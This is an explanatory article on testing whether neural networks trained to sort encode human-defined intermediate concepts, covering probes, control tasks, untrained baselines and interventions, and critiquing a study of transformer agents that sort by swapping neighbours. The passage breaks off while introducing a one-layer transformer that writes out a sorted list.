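# Testing whether neural networks trained on sorting and similar tasks encode human-defined intermediate concepts

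## Sorting, intermediate concepts and the ways to look for them in a network

Sorting means putting the elements of a list in order, for instance from the smallest number to the largest. Programmers have many standard methods for it, each with explicit steps that a person can follow by hand. Neural networks can also learn to sort, usually without being given the steps. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly gives the network examples, measures how far its answers are from the correct ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained network turns (3,2,6,1,5,4) into (1,2,3,4,5,6), but what it computes along the way is an open question because the training only rewarded the answer.

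Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that examines the inside of trained networks. Its researchers like sorting, arithmetic and logic puzzles because they know which quantities a sensible procedure would compute between input and output, and can look for those quantities in the network. An intermediate concept is a quantity of this kind, defined by people, that a known algorithm works out before it reaches the answer, such as the rank of an element in a list or the carried digit in a sum. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (Bhalla, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses sorting because it has a finite number of states, well-defined best solutions and in-between states that people can interpret. The paper also makes the stronger claim that sorting's clear goal helps to credit findings to the network's architecture.

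### One function, several algorithms

A function pairs each input with an output. The sorting function, for example, pairs (3,2,6,1,5,4) with (1,2,3,4,5,6). An algorithm also specifies the steps for getting from the input to the output. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) represent an algorithm as a graph with input nodes, output nodes, and inner nodes between them that hold the intermediate values. Two algorithms can compute the same function and have quite different inner nodes.

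Three textbook methods show this on the example list. Bubble sort goes from left to right, comparing each pair of neighbours and swapping them if they are in the wrong order. On its first pass over (3,2,6,1,5,4), it swaps 3 and 2, leaves 3 and 6 alone, and then moves 6 past 1, 5 and 4 to the end. Insertion sort builds up a sorted part on the left and inserts each new element into its place there. Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest element in the unsorted part and swaps it with the first element of that part.

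| Algorithm | Moment | The list at that moment | Inversions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | after one pass | (2,3,1,5,4,6) | 3 |
| Insertion sort | after four elements | (1,2,3,6,5,4) | 3 |
| Selection sort | after one exchange | (1,2,6,3,5,4) | 4 |

An inversion is any pair of elements in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. The example list starts with seven: 3 before 2, 3 before 1, 2 before 1, 6 before 1, 6 before 5, 6 before 4, and 5 before 4. A descent is an inversion between two neighbours, and the list has three: (3,2), (6,1) and (5,4). Swapping the elements of a descent removes exactly one inversion, so sorting this list by swapping neighbours takes at least seven swaps. An element's successor is the smallest element in the list that is larger than it. In the example list, the successor of 3 is 4. In (31,12,70), the successor of 12 is 31, and finding it requires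 looking at the other elements.

Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell which of the three methods ran. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, gives a smaller example. The formulas 2x+2 and 2(x+1) give the same answer for every x, but a machine following the first computes 2x along the way, while one following the second computes x+1. On the standard view, a network implements an algorithm when it has internal parts that correspond to the steps. Morrison thinks this view has not been very productive, because nobody has found those parts in most networks, and he proposes looking at learning speed instead. A network that implements 2(x+1) needs a single adjustment to reach 4(x+1), so it should learn 4x+4 faster than 4x+2. A network that implements 2x+2 should learn 4x+2 faster. He trained two small networks of the same design on the same numbers, with different random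 starting points. One then learned the 4x+4 kind of mapping faster, and the other learned the 4x+2 kind faster. Two networks are not much evidence for a new definition, but they suggest that the random starting point can determine which of two algorithms with identical outputs a network learns. Most work on sorting keeps to the standard view and looks for the internal parts.

### The parts of a network that matter here

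Many of the networks in these experiments are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes its input as discrete symbols called tokens, here one for each number in the list. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that training adjusts. The length of this vector is the embedding dimension. Before training, nothing marks the token for 5 as larger than the token for 4, so the network has to learn the order of the numbers.

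Information then moves between positions through attention. From the embedding at one position the network calculates a query vector $q$, from the embedding at another a key vector $k$, and the attention score between the two is

$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each vector. In a standard transformer, a higher score means that the first position takes in more of what stands at the second. One round of this processing makes up a layer, and larger networks stack many layers. All the numbers that a network holds internally for a given input (embeddings, scores, the activations that leave each layer) count as its representation of that input.

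A seed is the random starting point of one training run. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce networks with different weights and sometimes, as with Morrison's two networks, different behaviour on new tasks. A concept found in a network trained from one seed may therefore be an accident of that seed.

### Four kinds of test

The commonest test is the probe, a small model that a researcher trains to predict a concept from the network's representation. A linear probe has the form

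$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the vector of numbers at a chosen place in the network, $W$ and $b$ are weights that belong only to the probe, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the concept is a number, such as a count of inversions, $g$ leaves the result unchanged. If it is a category, $g$ is the softmax function, which converts a set of numbers into probabilities. The researcher keeps the network's weights fixed, runs it on thousands of lists, and records $h$ and the true value of the concept for each one. The researcher then fits $W$ and $b$ on some of the lists and scores the probe on the others. The score for categories is the share of correct answers. For numbers it is R², the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

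A good probe score shows that the concept can be decoded from the representation, but not that the network uses it. A bad score from a linear probe does not show that the concept is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe can fail on information that only a non-linear probe can recover.

A comparison metric requires no training. The researcher directly measures how well the network's internal values agree with the concept. Bhalla and colleagues calculate the share of pairs of elements whose scores in a row of attention scores are in the same order as their values. For example, suppose a network gives the elements 3, 2, 6, 1, 5 and 4 the scores 0.40, 0.31, 0.93, 0.08, 0.62 and 0.70. Of the 15 pairs, only 5 and 4 are in the wrong order, so the share is 14/15, or 93 per cent. Kendall's rank correlation rescales this share by doubling it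 and subtracting one, which gives 0.87 here. Because the metric has no fitted parameters, it cannot learn to compute the concept itself, but it can detect only the relationships the researcher thought to compare.

It also needs a baseline. Random scores agree with the true order on half the pairs on average. But if each of six tokens has a fixed random score, the typical departure from 50 per cent is about 18 points, so a single untrained network can reach 68 per cent by luck. A researcher who looks at several rows or layers and picks the best can get an even higher figure by chance.

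In a very small network, researchers can read the weights directly. If the network has one attention layer and a few dozen tokens, they can calculate the attention score between every possible pair of tokens and check, for example, whether it always rises with the size of the number. The finding then covers every input, not just a sample. This quickly gets hard as networks grow, because each value in the representation comes to depend on long chains of other values.

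The remaining kind of test changes the network. Ablation removes a component. If sorting then fails, the network depended on that component, but this doesn't show what the component computed. An intervention sets an internal value and compares the new output with what the algorithm predicts. If they match, the network uses the concept, which is more than the concept being decodable. In addition, for example, the units in 27+35 produce a carry of 1, while those in 21+35 produce none. If a network adds in the schoolbook way, copying the internal carry from 21+35 into its run on 27+35 should change the answer from 62 to 52. Similarly, if a network chooses swaps by comparing internal ranks, exchanging the ranks it holds for the final 5 and 4 in the example list should stop it from proposing to swap them.

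### What a probe can compute without the network

The input contains the whole list, and the ranks, the number of inversions and the state of insertion sort after four elements are all functions of that list, so a probe with access to the list can compute them itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, noted that if a representation preserves its input completely, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Neuroscientists met this problem earlier and, as Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) explain in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, speak of "decoding from the retina". A strong decoder can recover objects from the cells of the eye, but nobody concludes that the eye recognises objects. The same paper points out that if each layer depends only on the one before it, a probe of unlimited power can decode from an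 early layer anything it can decode from a late one, which complicates comparisons between layers.

The obvious answer is to keep the probe weak, and linear probes are popular for this reason. On sorting, this helps less than one would hope. Take the example list as six raw numbers, with no network at all. Whether there is a descent at a given place depends on whether one number minus its neighbour is positive, and a linear probe can calculate a difference, so it detects every descent without error. Inversions look harder, because counting them means comparing all fifteen pairs. But multiply each element by its position and add up the results, which is again a linear operation. For the example list this gives

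$$1\cdot3 + 2\cdot2 + 3\cdot6 + 4\cdot1 + 5\cdot5 + 6\cdot4 = 78$$

and the rule "32 minus a third of the sum" then estimates 6 inversions where the truth is 7. Across all 720 orderings of six numbers, that rule has an R² of 0.96. A researcher who probed a trained network for the number of inversions and found an R² of 0.96 would have found nothing that the raw input doesn't already offer.

If a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 6 once, every element's rank equals the element itself, and its successor is always one more. A probe can therefore predict rank from the token's identity alone. This works even on an untrained network, because six random embeddings with six or more dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, which lets a linear probe assign any number to each of them. Separating rank from identity requires lists in which the same number has different ranks. For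 example, 31 ranks second in (31,12,70) and first in (31,45,70).

### Random labels, untrained networks and targeted edits

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself rather than from the representations it reads. They worked with language, where a typical probe predicts whether a word is a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Linguistic knowledge cannot help with this task, so a probe that does well must have memorised the words' categories. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer, which can represent non-linear relations,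 was almost equally accurate on the real task, at 97.3 per cent, but it reached 92.8 per cent on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control of this form can never label "love" as a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, which makes it a pure memory exercise unlike the task it is meant to check. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, although the paper's other experiments suggested it was the most selective of those compared. The paper questions the assumption that success with random labels is due to the probe alone.

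More recent work also uses random labels, but tailors them to the shortcut a probe might take. The 2026 paper *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore gives all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat it. A similar control for a probe that predicts rank in a sorting task would shuffle the ranks among all the occurrences of 31, then among all the occurrences of 12, and so on. A probe can beat that control only if it reads more than the identity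 of the number.

Untrained networks give another baseline, and how well probes do on them varies widely by task. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on a language network with an untrained upper part got 96.3 per cent of word categories right, against 96.6 for a fully trained layer. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) looked for the quantities in a closed-form solution to a mathematical task and could decode many of them before any training, in some cases nearly as well as afterwards. For one family of quantities, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the initial score and a perfect one. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), by contrast, the network has to follow a chain of links through a permutation, and probes on an untrained copy stayed within 0.008 of chance. Probes with shuffled labels never exceeded 0.19, where chance was one in sixteen. The results probably differ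 because the concepts do. Some quantities, like the count of inversions, are close to a linear function of the input, and random weights largely preserve them. The endpoint of a chain of look-ups is far from linear, so a network has to compute it before a linear probe can find it. Sorting involves both kinds of concept, so tests on it need the untrained baseline. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) also runs its probes for the intermediate steps of addition, multiplication and two other algorithms on an identical model with random weights.

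Even a probe that beats these baselines may be measuring the wrong thing. Klein (2026) gives a two-line proof in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let $T$ be the concept and $N$ another attribute, both either 0 or 1, and compare the scores $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Both scores rank every case with $T=1$ above every case with $T=0$, so both are perfect by the usual measure of ranking accuracy, but $s_2$ also changes with $N$. Klein found the same problem in practice with probes trained to read reviewers' opinions of a restaurant's service from the internal states of language models. In the training data, opinions of food and service agreed 90 per cent of the time. In one model, rewriting only the remarks about food shifted the service score by 54 to 83 per cent of the distance between a good and a bad verdict, depending on the probe, although the probes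 were statistically tied for accuracy. Training on data without the correlation removed most, but not all, of the systematic shift.

In sorting, the concept might be a number's rank and the unwanted attribute its size, which are correlated in any random list. Targeted edits are much easier here than in Klein's work, where two language models had to judge whether each edit had changed only what it should, and rejected more than half of the food edits. Changing (31,12,70) to (31,45,70) moves 31 from second place to first without changing its size, so no such judgment is needed. A probe for rank must respond to that edit, but not to changing (31,12,70) to (40,12,70), which alters the first number's size and keeps its rank.

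How strictly to limit a probe depends on the goal, and Ivanova and colleagues argue that people often disagree about the right probe because their goals differ. If the aim is to learn whether a representation contains a concept in any form, a probe of any power will do. If the aim is to learn whether the next layer could easily extract the concept, the probe should resemble what that layer can compute. A linear probe only roughly approximates this, because most layers are not linear. To decide which of two sets of concepts fits a network better, they recommend reversing the probe, so that it predicts the representation from the concepts. For example, insertion sort and selection sort might both be decodable from the same network, but the one whose states account for more of the internal activity is the better description. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) develops this reversed design, which it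 calls an encoding probe, partly because ordinary probes work poorly when concepts correlate with one another.

### When a network has a concept

None of these controls tests whether the network uses the concept. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, made use one of four requirements for having a concept, adapted from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The concept must be grounded, meaning that the network's answers respond to the relevant features of the input. Its occurrences must be tokens of one type, meaning that the same detector finds the concept whichever other concepts appear with it. It must be modular, meaning that removing it leaves other concepts intact. It must also be causal, meaning that removing it damages exactly those answers that depend on it. They regard these tests as necessary but not sufficient.

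Lovering and Pavlick ran the tests on image networks with 18 invented categories, each a combination of a layout, a shape and a type of outline. The networks named about 98 per cent of the images correctly, linear probes recognised the components in unfamiliar combinations well above chance, and erasing one component mostly left the others readable. In the causal test, erasing the layout should have reduced a classifier working from the same representation to guessing among the three layouts, but its accuracy stayed far above that in every network. Erasing more aggressively also failed, because it damaged all the components together. Either the probe found the layout in one part of the representation while the classifier relied on another, or the erasure was too weak, and Lovering and Pavlick leave both possibilities open.

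Their erasure method starts from a trained probe. If $w$ is the direction in the representation that the probe reads, then

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

removes whatever part of $h$ lies along $w$ and leaves the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns against reading too much into either result. If performance survives, the network may hold a second copy of the information. If it drops, the erasure may have taken other information with it. The review recommends probes mainly as a source of hypotheses for causal tests, and it wants studies to report control tasks, trends across layers, and stability across seeds and samples of data.

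The carried digit shows why the causal test is necessary. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on language models doing arithmetic, for the carry into each digit, the carry out of it and the digit itself. The accuracy of the carry probes was stable across layers and versions of a model. But shifting the representation along the direction a probe had found did not correctly change the carry of a chosen digit. The probes could decode the carry, but the experiment did not show that the models used it in that form.

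Interventions can mislead in the same way as probes if the method for locating a value is too flexible. To copy an intermediate value from one run into another, researchers must first locate it in the representation, usually by training a map to find it. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, if the map can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. In their experiments, such maps also worked on networks that had not learned the task. A small network with random weights responded as a chosen algorithm predicts in over 80 per cent of interventions. On a task about which of two people in a sentence receives something, language models with random weights did so in 100 per cent. With linear maps on the same language task, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect fit. The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that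 it can be learned from limited data, so testing on fresh inputs is still worthwhile. However, the random networks also passed on inputs held back for testing. An intervention on a sorting network therefore needs the same precautions as a probe: a simple map or a location fixed in advance, tests on new lists, and a check that an untrained network fails.

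## A transformer that sorts by swapping neighbours

Bhalla and colleagues used a metric, rather than a probe, to compare one row of attention scores from a small sorting transformer directly with the true order of the numbers. The transformer receives a list, chooses two neighbours to swap, receives the new list and chooses again until the list is in order. Researchers can therefore compare each choice with a rule, not just the final answer.

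Their main conclusion is that networks with small embedding dimensions already sorted almost perfectly, but the scores inside larger ones matched the true order better. They call the order given by these scores a "world model", a term for an internal representation of a situation that a system can use to choose its actions.

### Learning from a reward

The researchers trained 475 networks, called agents, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions instead of from correct answers. Each agent had an embedding layer, one attention head, and a linear layer that scores every possible swap. The agent uses these scores to choose a swap. A list of six numbers has five possible swaps, one for each pair of neighbours, and a list of eight has seven. The agents had to learn the order of the numbers from rewards alone.

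An agent earned 1 for the swap that completed the sorting and −0.001 for every other swap. A run ended when the list was in order or after 1,000 swaps. Rewards also lost 1 per cent of their value with each step of delay. The list (3,2,6,1,5,4) has seven inversions and needs seven swaps, so the best possible total is

$$0.99^6 - 0.001\,(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^5) \approx 0.936$$

A wrong swap adds an inversion that the agent must later remove, so one such mistake makes the run two swaps longer and lowers the total to about 0.915. The order in which the agent fixes descents doesn't affect the total. Every swap of a descent removes exactly one inversion, so any sequence of such swaps takes seven steps and earns 0.936. The reward therefore wouldn't explain any preference trained agents might show for one descent over another.

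The training method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has two parts. The actor gives each swap a probability, and the critic predicts how much reward is still to come. When a swap turns out better than the critic predicted, PPO raises its probability, but only by a limited amount at a time. Let $r$ be the new probability of a swap divided by the old one, and let $A$ be the amount by which the result beat the prediction. PPO tries to increase the average of

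$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,0.9,\,1.1)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any value of $r$ outside the range from 0.9 to 1.1 with the nearest end of that range. Suppose an agent swapped 6 and 1 with a probability of 0.20 and it went well. Nothing in this expression favours pushing the probability above 0.22 in the same round of updates. The agents practised on eight copies of the task in parallel, with 128 swaps in each copy between updates, for a total of 1, 2 or 10 million swaps.

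An untrained agent finds the reward only by chance. Six elements have 720 orderings, so 1,000 random swaps reach the sorted one about 1.4 times on average. Eight elements have 40,320 orderings, so a random agent reaches the sorted one about once in forty runs of 1,000 swaps. That gives it roughly 25 successes to learn from in a million swaps, so it's no surprise that agents more often failed to become accurate at length 8.

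### Accuracy, order and drops

Bhalla and colleagues count a swap as correct if it fixes a descent, and accuracy is the share of correct swaps. In (3,2,6,1,5,4), for example, swapping 3 and 2, 6 and 1, or 5 and 4 is correct.

They measure inner order as the share of correctly ordered pairs in the last row of the attention matrix, which holds the scores between the last element of the list and every element. The invented scores from the earlier example (0.40, 0.31, 0.93, 0.08, 0.62 and 0.70 for 3, 2, 6, 1, 5 and 4) put 93 per cent of pairs in the correct order.

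Another measure relates the scores to the agent's choice of swap. For each pair of neighbours, the researchers subtracted the right score from the left. A large positive result means that the scores drop steeply from left to right, as they should where a large number stands before a small one. The researchers counted how often the agent swapped the pair with the largest drop, and how often it swapped one of the two pairs with the largest drops. The drops for the same invented scores are as follows.

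| Neighbours | Drop in score | Descent? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0.40 − 0.31 = 0.09 | yes |
| 2 and 6 | 0.31 − 0.93 = −0.62 | no |
| 6 and 1 | 0.93 − 0.08 = 0.85 | yes |
| 1 and 5 | 0.08 − 0.62 = −0.54 | no |
| 5 and 4 | 0.62 − 0.70 = −0.08 | yes |

Here, an agent that swaps 6 and 1 matches the largest drop, while one that swaps 3 and 2 matches only the top two. Swapping 5 and 4 is just as good but matches neither.

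### What the agents did

The researchers tested embedding dimensions from 2 to 128. Agents trained on 10 million swaps with lists of six reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy at a dimension of about 6, but the other measures kept improving until about 30. Agreement with the overall order levelled off at 87 per cent of pairs for lists of six, and at 78 per cent for the length-8 agents that sorted accurately. The chosen swap was the largest drop in 76.2 per cent of cases at length 6 and 76.8 per cent at length 8, and was among the two largest in 94.0 and 92.5 per cent respectively.

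Chance is unlikely to explain the order result. Agreement of 87 per cent amounts to 13 of the 15 pairs. If the six tokens had random fixed scores, only 20 of the 720 possible orders would agree with the true one on that many pairs or more. A single agent with random scores could reach 87 per cent, but the average over many such agents would be 50 per cent. Bhalla and colleagues did not measure untrained networks, but this matters less here than it would for a probe, because nothing was fitted that could inflate the score.

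Still, 87 per cent means that about two pairs in fifteen are in the wrong order, and 78 per cent means about six in twenty-eight. This is odd for agents that hardly ever make a wrong swap, because every pair of consecutive numbers is the only descent in some list, as 5 and 4 are in (1,2,3,5,4,6), and an accurate agent has to swap them. This could be partly because the rule tolerates small errors. If the scores for 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 and 6 in that list were 0.08, 0.31, 0.40, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.93, they would rise throughout, as if the list were already sorted. But the smallest rise is between 5 and 4, so the "largest drop" (here −0.08) still picks the right pair. Alternatively, the network may get some of its information about order from somewhere other than the last row.

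Plots for two accurate agents show where the order errors arise. In both, the average score of each token rises steadily from the smallest number to the largest. In the agent with the fewest order errors, each token's scores stay close to their average. In the other agent, which is an ordinary accurate one, each token's scores vary widely from list to list, so the scores of neighbouring numbers often overlap. Some variation is expected, because the query behind the last row comes from the list's last element. The row can therefore be well ordered when the list ends in 4 and less so when it ends in 2.

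Bhalla and colleagues infer from the ordered scores that the embeddings line up by size along some direction. This is true, but six random embeddings with six or more dimensions almost always have such a direction too. The trained network has learned such a direction, which is a real result, but this doesn't mean that size is the main difference between its embeddings.

### The largest drop against a random correct swap

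The 76.2 per cent match should be compared with the score of an agent that has a perfect inner order and picks one of the correct swaps at random. An agent choosing among all five swaps at random would match 20 per cent of the time, but that baseline is too low, because these agents almost always fix a descent and the largest drop is normally a descent too. In a list with only one descent, an accurate agent must choose it, whatever rule it follows. Bhalla and colleagues do not report the fairer baseline, but one can calculate it.

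If a list has $d$ descents, a random correct swap is the largest drop with probability $1/d$. It is among the two largest with probability $2/d$, or with certainty if $d$ is 1 or 2. The number of orderings of $n$ elements with exactly $d$ descents is the Eulerian number $A(n,d)$.

| Descents | Lists of 6 | Lists of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 247 |
| 2 | 302 | 4,293 |
| 3 | 302 | 15,619 |
| 4 | 57 | 15,619 |
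| 5 | 1 | 4,293 |
| 6 | – | 247 |
| 7 | – | 1 |

If every unsorted list is equally common, the baseline for the largest drop is

$$\frac{1}{n!-1}\sum_{d=1}^{n-1}\frac{A(n,d)}{d}$$

For lists of six this gives

$$\frac{57 + 151 + 100.67 + 14.25 + 0.2}{719} \approx 0.45$$

and for lists of eight it gives 0.31. Replacing $1/d$ with the probability for the top two gives 0.82 and 0.61. So the reported 76.2 per cent should be set against 45, and the reported 94.0 per cent against 82.

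The baseline rises further if the cases come from complete sorting runs. A list with seven inversions passes through one list with six, one with five, and so on down to one. Nearly every run therefore includes one of the five lists with a single inversion, although these are only five of the 719 unsorted lists of six. Lists near the end of a run have few descents, so an accurate agent has little choice. If we assume that a run is equally likely to pass through any of the lists with a given number of inversions, the estimated baselines for lists of six become 61 per cent for the largest drop and 91 per cent for the top two. For lists of eight they become 45 and 77 per cent. The assumption is not exactly true, but it seems to cause little error. For lists of four, where every run can be followed by hand, it gives 83 per cent for the largest drop, compared with an exact figure of 84.

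| Measure | Reported | Random correct swap, all lists equally common | Random correct swap, over sorting runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drop, length 6 | 76.2% | 45% | about 61% |
| Top two, length 6 | 94.0% | 82% | about 91% |
| Largest drop, length 8 | 76.8% | 31% | about 45% |
| Top two, length 8 | 92.5% | 61% | about 77% |

On either version, the agents choose the largest drop more often than they would by chance. The evidence is stronger at length 8, where there are more descents to choose from, even though the reported percentages are nearly the same for both lengths. The top-two result at length 6 is the weakest, at most 12 percentage points above the baseline and possibly only 3.

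Using the baselines over sorting runs at length 6, an agent that picks the largest drop on 39 per cent of its moves and a random correct swap on the others would match the largest drop 76 per cent of the time and the top two about 95 per cent of the time, very close to what the researchers found. If all lists are equally common, the agent would have to pick the largest drop by rule on 57 per cent of its moves to reach the same 76 per cent. Neither calculation fits an agent that always takes the largest drop.

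But the real agents' order is imperfect, which lowers the baseline. If the scores were unrelated to the numbers, a random correct swap would match the largest drop only about 20 per cent of the time at length 6. The right baseline for a row that is 87 per cent correct is below the figures in the table, but how far below is hard to estimate without the agents' scores. The cleanest way to find it would be to keep each agent's actual scores and replace its choices with random correct swaps.

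The same reasoning applies to a correlation in the paper. Across all agents, those with a better inner order also matched the largest drop more often, with an $r^2$ of 0.56, meaning that a straight-line fit on one measure accounts for 56 per cent of the variation in the other. This may not mean that agents use the order to choose their swaps, because an agent that picks correct swaps at random would show a similar trend. Its match rate would rise from about 20 per cent with meaningless scores to 45 per cent with perfect ones. Better scores give true descents larger drops, so correct swaps match the rule's choice more often even if the agent never follows the rule.

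So some preference for large drops probably remains, and since the reward does not explain it, something in the network or its training must. Large drops may be safer. An agent with slightly unreliable scores may confuse 5 and 4 but is unlikely to confuse 6 and 1, and a wrong swap adds two moves. During training, swaps of very different numbers would then have succeeded more consistently than swaps of close ones. If this explanation is right, agents should follow the rule less as their inner order improves and the risk of confusion falls. The reported trend goes the other way, but it is partly built into the measure, so it is only weak evidence against the explanation.

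### Why the rule is not bubble sort

Bhalla and colleagues describe the agents' moves as bubble-sort style, and interpret their results as evidence of a bubble sort circuit, a part of the network that carries out bubble sort. Bubble sort and the largest-drop rule both swap neighbours and need exactly as many swaps as the list has inversions, but they are different algorithms. On (3,2,6,1,5,4), bubble sort first swaps 3 and 2, while the largest-drop rule first swaps 6 and 1.

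Bubble sort and the largest-drop rule also have different intermediate concepts. Each pass of bubble sort puts another of the largest elements in its final position, so the length of the finished part at the right is an intermediate concept. The largest-drop rule's intermediate concepts are the scores of all the elements and the differences between neighbours, and it has no passes or finished part. Bubble sort compares only two neighbours at a time and needs no global order, so if the agents use a global order to choose their swaps, that is evidence against bubble sort.

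A more basic obstacle is that an agent sees only the current list, while bubble sort's next step also depends on how far the current pass has got. If (2,3,1,6,5,4) is the original input, bubble sort leaves 2 and 3 in place and then swaps 3 and 1. But the same list also appears halfway through the first pass over (3,2,6,1,5,4), after the swaps of 3 and 2 and of 6 and 1. Bubble sort then swaps 6 and 5. An agent without memory cannot reproduce both choices. It could at most follow a simplified version, such as always swapping the leftmost neighbours that are out of order, and the largest-drop rule is a different simplification.

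This also makes it hard to accept the paper's suggestion that bubble sort is the easiest and most effective solution for an agent to reach. All correct swaps are equally effective here, and the measurements compare the agents with the largest drop, not with bubble sort. A direct test would record how often agents choose the leftmost descent, the largest drop and other correct swaps in lists where these differ. Such lists must have more than one descent, as (3,2,6,1,5,4) does.

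What the paper calls a "local greedy trap" has a similar problem. A greedy method takes whatever looks best at the moment, and it falls into a trap when this leads to a worse result later. This can't happen when sorting by swapping neighbours, because every unsorted list contains a descent, and fixing any descent brings the list exactly one swap closer to sorted. An agent that looks only at neighbouring elements and fixes the first descent it finds is therefore both greedy and optimal. The paper's own accuracy measure is consistent with this, since it counts every fixed descent as correct. Failing to learn an overall order may make an agent's choices harder to predict, but it does not trap the agent.

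### What the effect of width could mean

The paper's most interesting result is that accuracy levels off at dimension 6, while the other measures level off only at dimension 30. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the networks were still changing beyond dimension 6. In the abstract on the website of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Bhalla and colleagues conclude that "model size improves interpretability in addition to performance". They also suggest that making a network wider than necessary could be a simple way to make its decisions easier to interpret.

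A single number per token is enough to put six tokens in order, so the capacity to store an order doesn't explain why so much width helps. More dimensions probably make a good arrangement easier to find in training, since the network has more ways to adjust one token's score without disturbing the others. But the queries and keys had the same dimension as the embeddings, so widening the embeddings widened them too. Each of the two sets of weights that produce them grew with the square of the width, from 36 weights at 6 dimensions to 900 at 30. The improvement could come from longer embeddings, longer queries and keys, or the larger number of weights. Widening the embeddings while keeping the queries and keys at 6 dimensions could separate these explanations.

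Wider agents do not necessarily use the same method more cleanly. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026), a different study of sorting, found that embedding dimension changes which of two solutions a transformer learns. If something similar happens among agents that swap neighbours, an average score that rises with width might reflect a growing share of agents with one solution rather than a gradual improvement in all of them. The spread of scores at each width would help to distinguish these explanations, because a mixture of two solutions should produce two clusters.

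A further limitation of the length-8 results is that the 78 per cent comes only from agents that sorted accurately. If a clear inner order helps an agent succeed, leaving out the failed agents raises the average. The figure describes successful agents well enough, but it does not measure how often training produces an ordered row. Determining whether order led to success or merely accompanied it would require at least a comparison with the failed agents.

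As for the practical suggestion, the improvement falls well short of a complete explanation. Predicting an agent's next swap from the largest drop would be wrong about a quarter of the time, even though the agent and the task are about as simple as they could be. The researchers describe their results as evidence of a general trend, limited to small single-head networks that swap neighbours. They leave to future work tests with noisy inputs and tests of whether the order survives when some of the weights are removed or rounded off. Without those tests, the wider networks' representations can be called more "robust" only in the sense that they are more consistent from one agent to another.

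### Whether the agents use the order

All of these measurements compare scores with choices in a network running normally. An ordered row of scores suggests that the agent uses it, particularly since attention scores determine how much information the last position takes in from each element. But the linear layer then turns that information into a choice of swap, and the comparisons don't show how. Bhalla and colleagues did not change any scores to see whether the choice would change too. Gatmiry and colleagues, by contrast, removed attention layers and redirected attention in their sorting networks.

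The largest-drop rule makes such a test easy to design. In the invented scores for (3,2,6,1,5,4), we could raise the score of the element 1 from 0.08 to 0.95 without changing the list. The drop between 6 and 1 would change from 0.85 to −0.02, and the largest drop would now be between 1 and 5, at 0.95 − 0.62 = 0.33. If the agent follows the rule, it should swap 1 and 5, a mistake that an accurate agent would otherwise almost never make. If it still swaps 6 and 1, its choice depends on something other than these scores.

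The specific mistake matters because altering the scores might disturb the network enough to cause errors of any kind. A network that was only disrupted would spread its choices over several swaps, while one that followed the rule would choose the predicted swap wherever the experimenter moved the largest drop. The prediction should also hold for changes that keep the scores within the network's normal range. For example, exchanging the original scores of 3 and 6 gives 3 a score of 0.93 and 6 a score of 0.40. The drop from 3 to 2 rises to 0.62, the largest in the list, and the drop from 6 to 1 falls to 0.32. The rule then predicts that the network will switch from swapping 6 and 1 to swapping 3 and 2, both of which are correct swaps. Repeating this test across widths would show whether the better order in wider networks affects what they do.

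## A one-layer transformer that finds the next larger number

Some transformers sort by writing out the sorted list one number at a time, unlike the agents that swap neighbours. The simplest version has a single layer of attention between its embeddings and its output, so researchers can read its method directly from its weights.

### Writing out the sorted list

Callum McDougall set a network of this kind as a public puzzle in *Mech Interp Challenge: October* (2023). The network works on sequences such as

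$$8,\ 3,\ 5\ \ |\ \ 3,\ 5,\ 8$$

where the bar stands for a separator token. From the separator onwards, the network has to predict the next token: 3 at the separator, 5 at the sorted 3, and 8 at the sorted 5. Training ignores its predictions elsewhere. The network is causal, meaning that each position takes in information only from itself and earlier positions. At the sorted 3 it therefore has access to the whole unsorted list but not to the 5 that it must predict. When it sorts a new list, each number it produces becomes the next token of its input.

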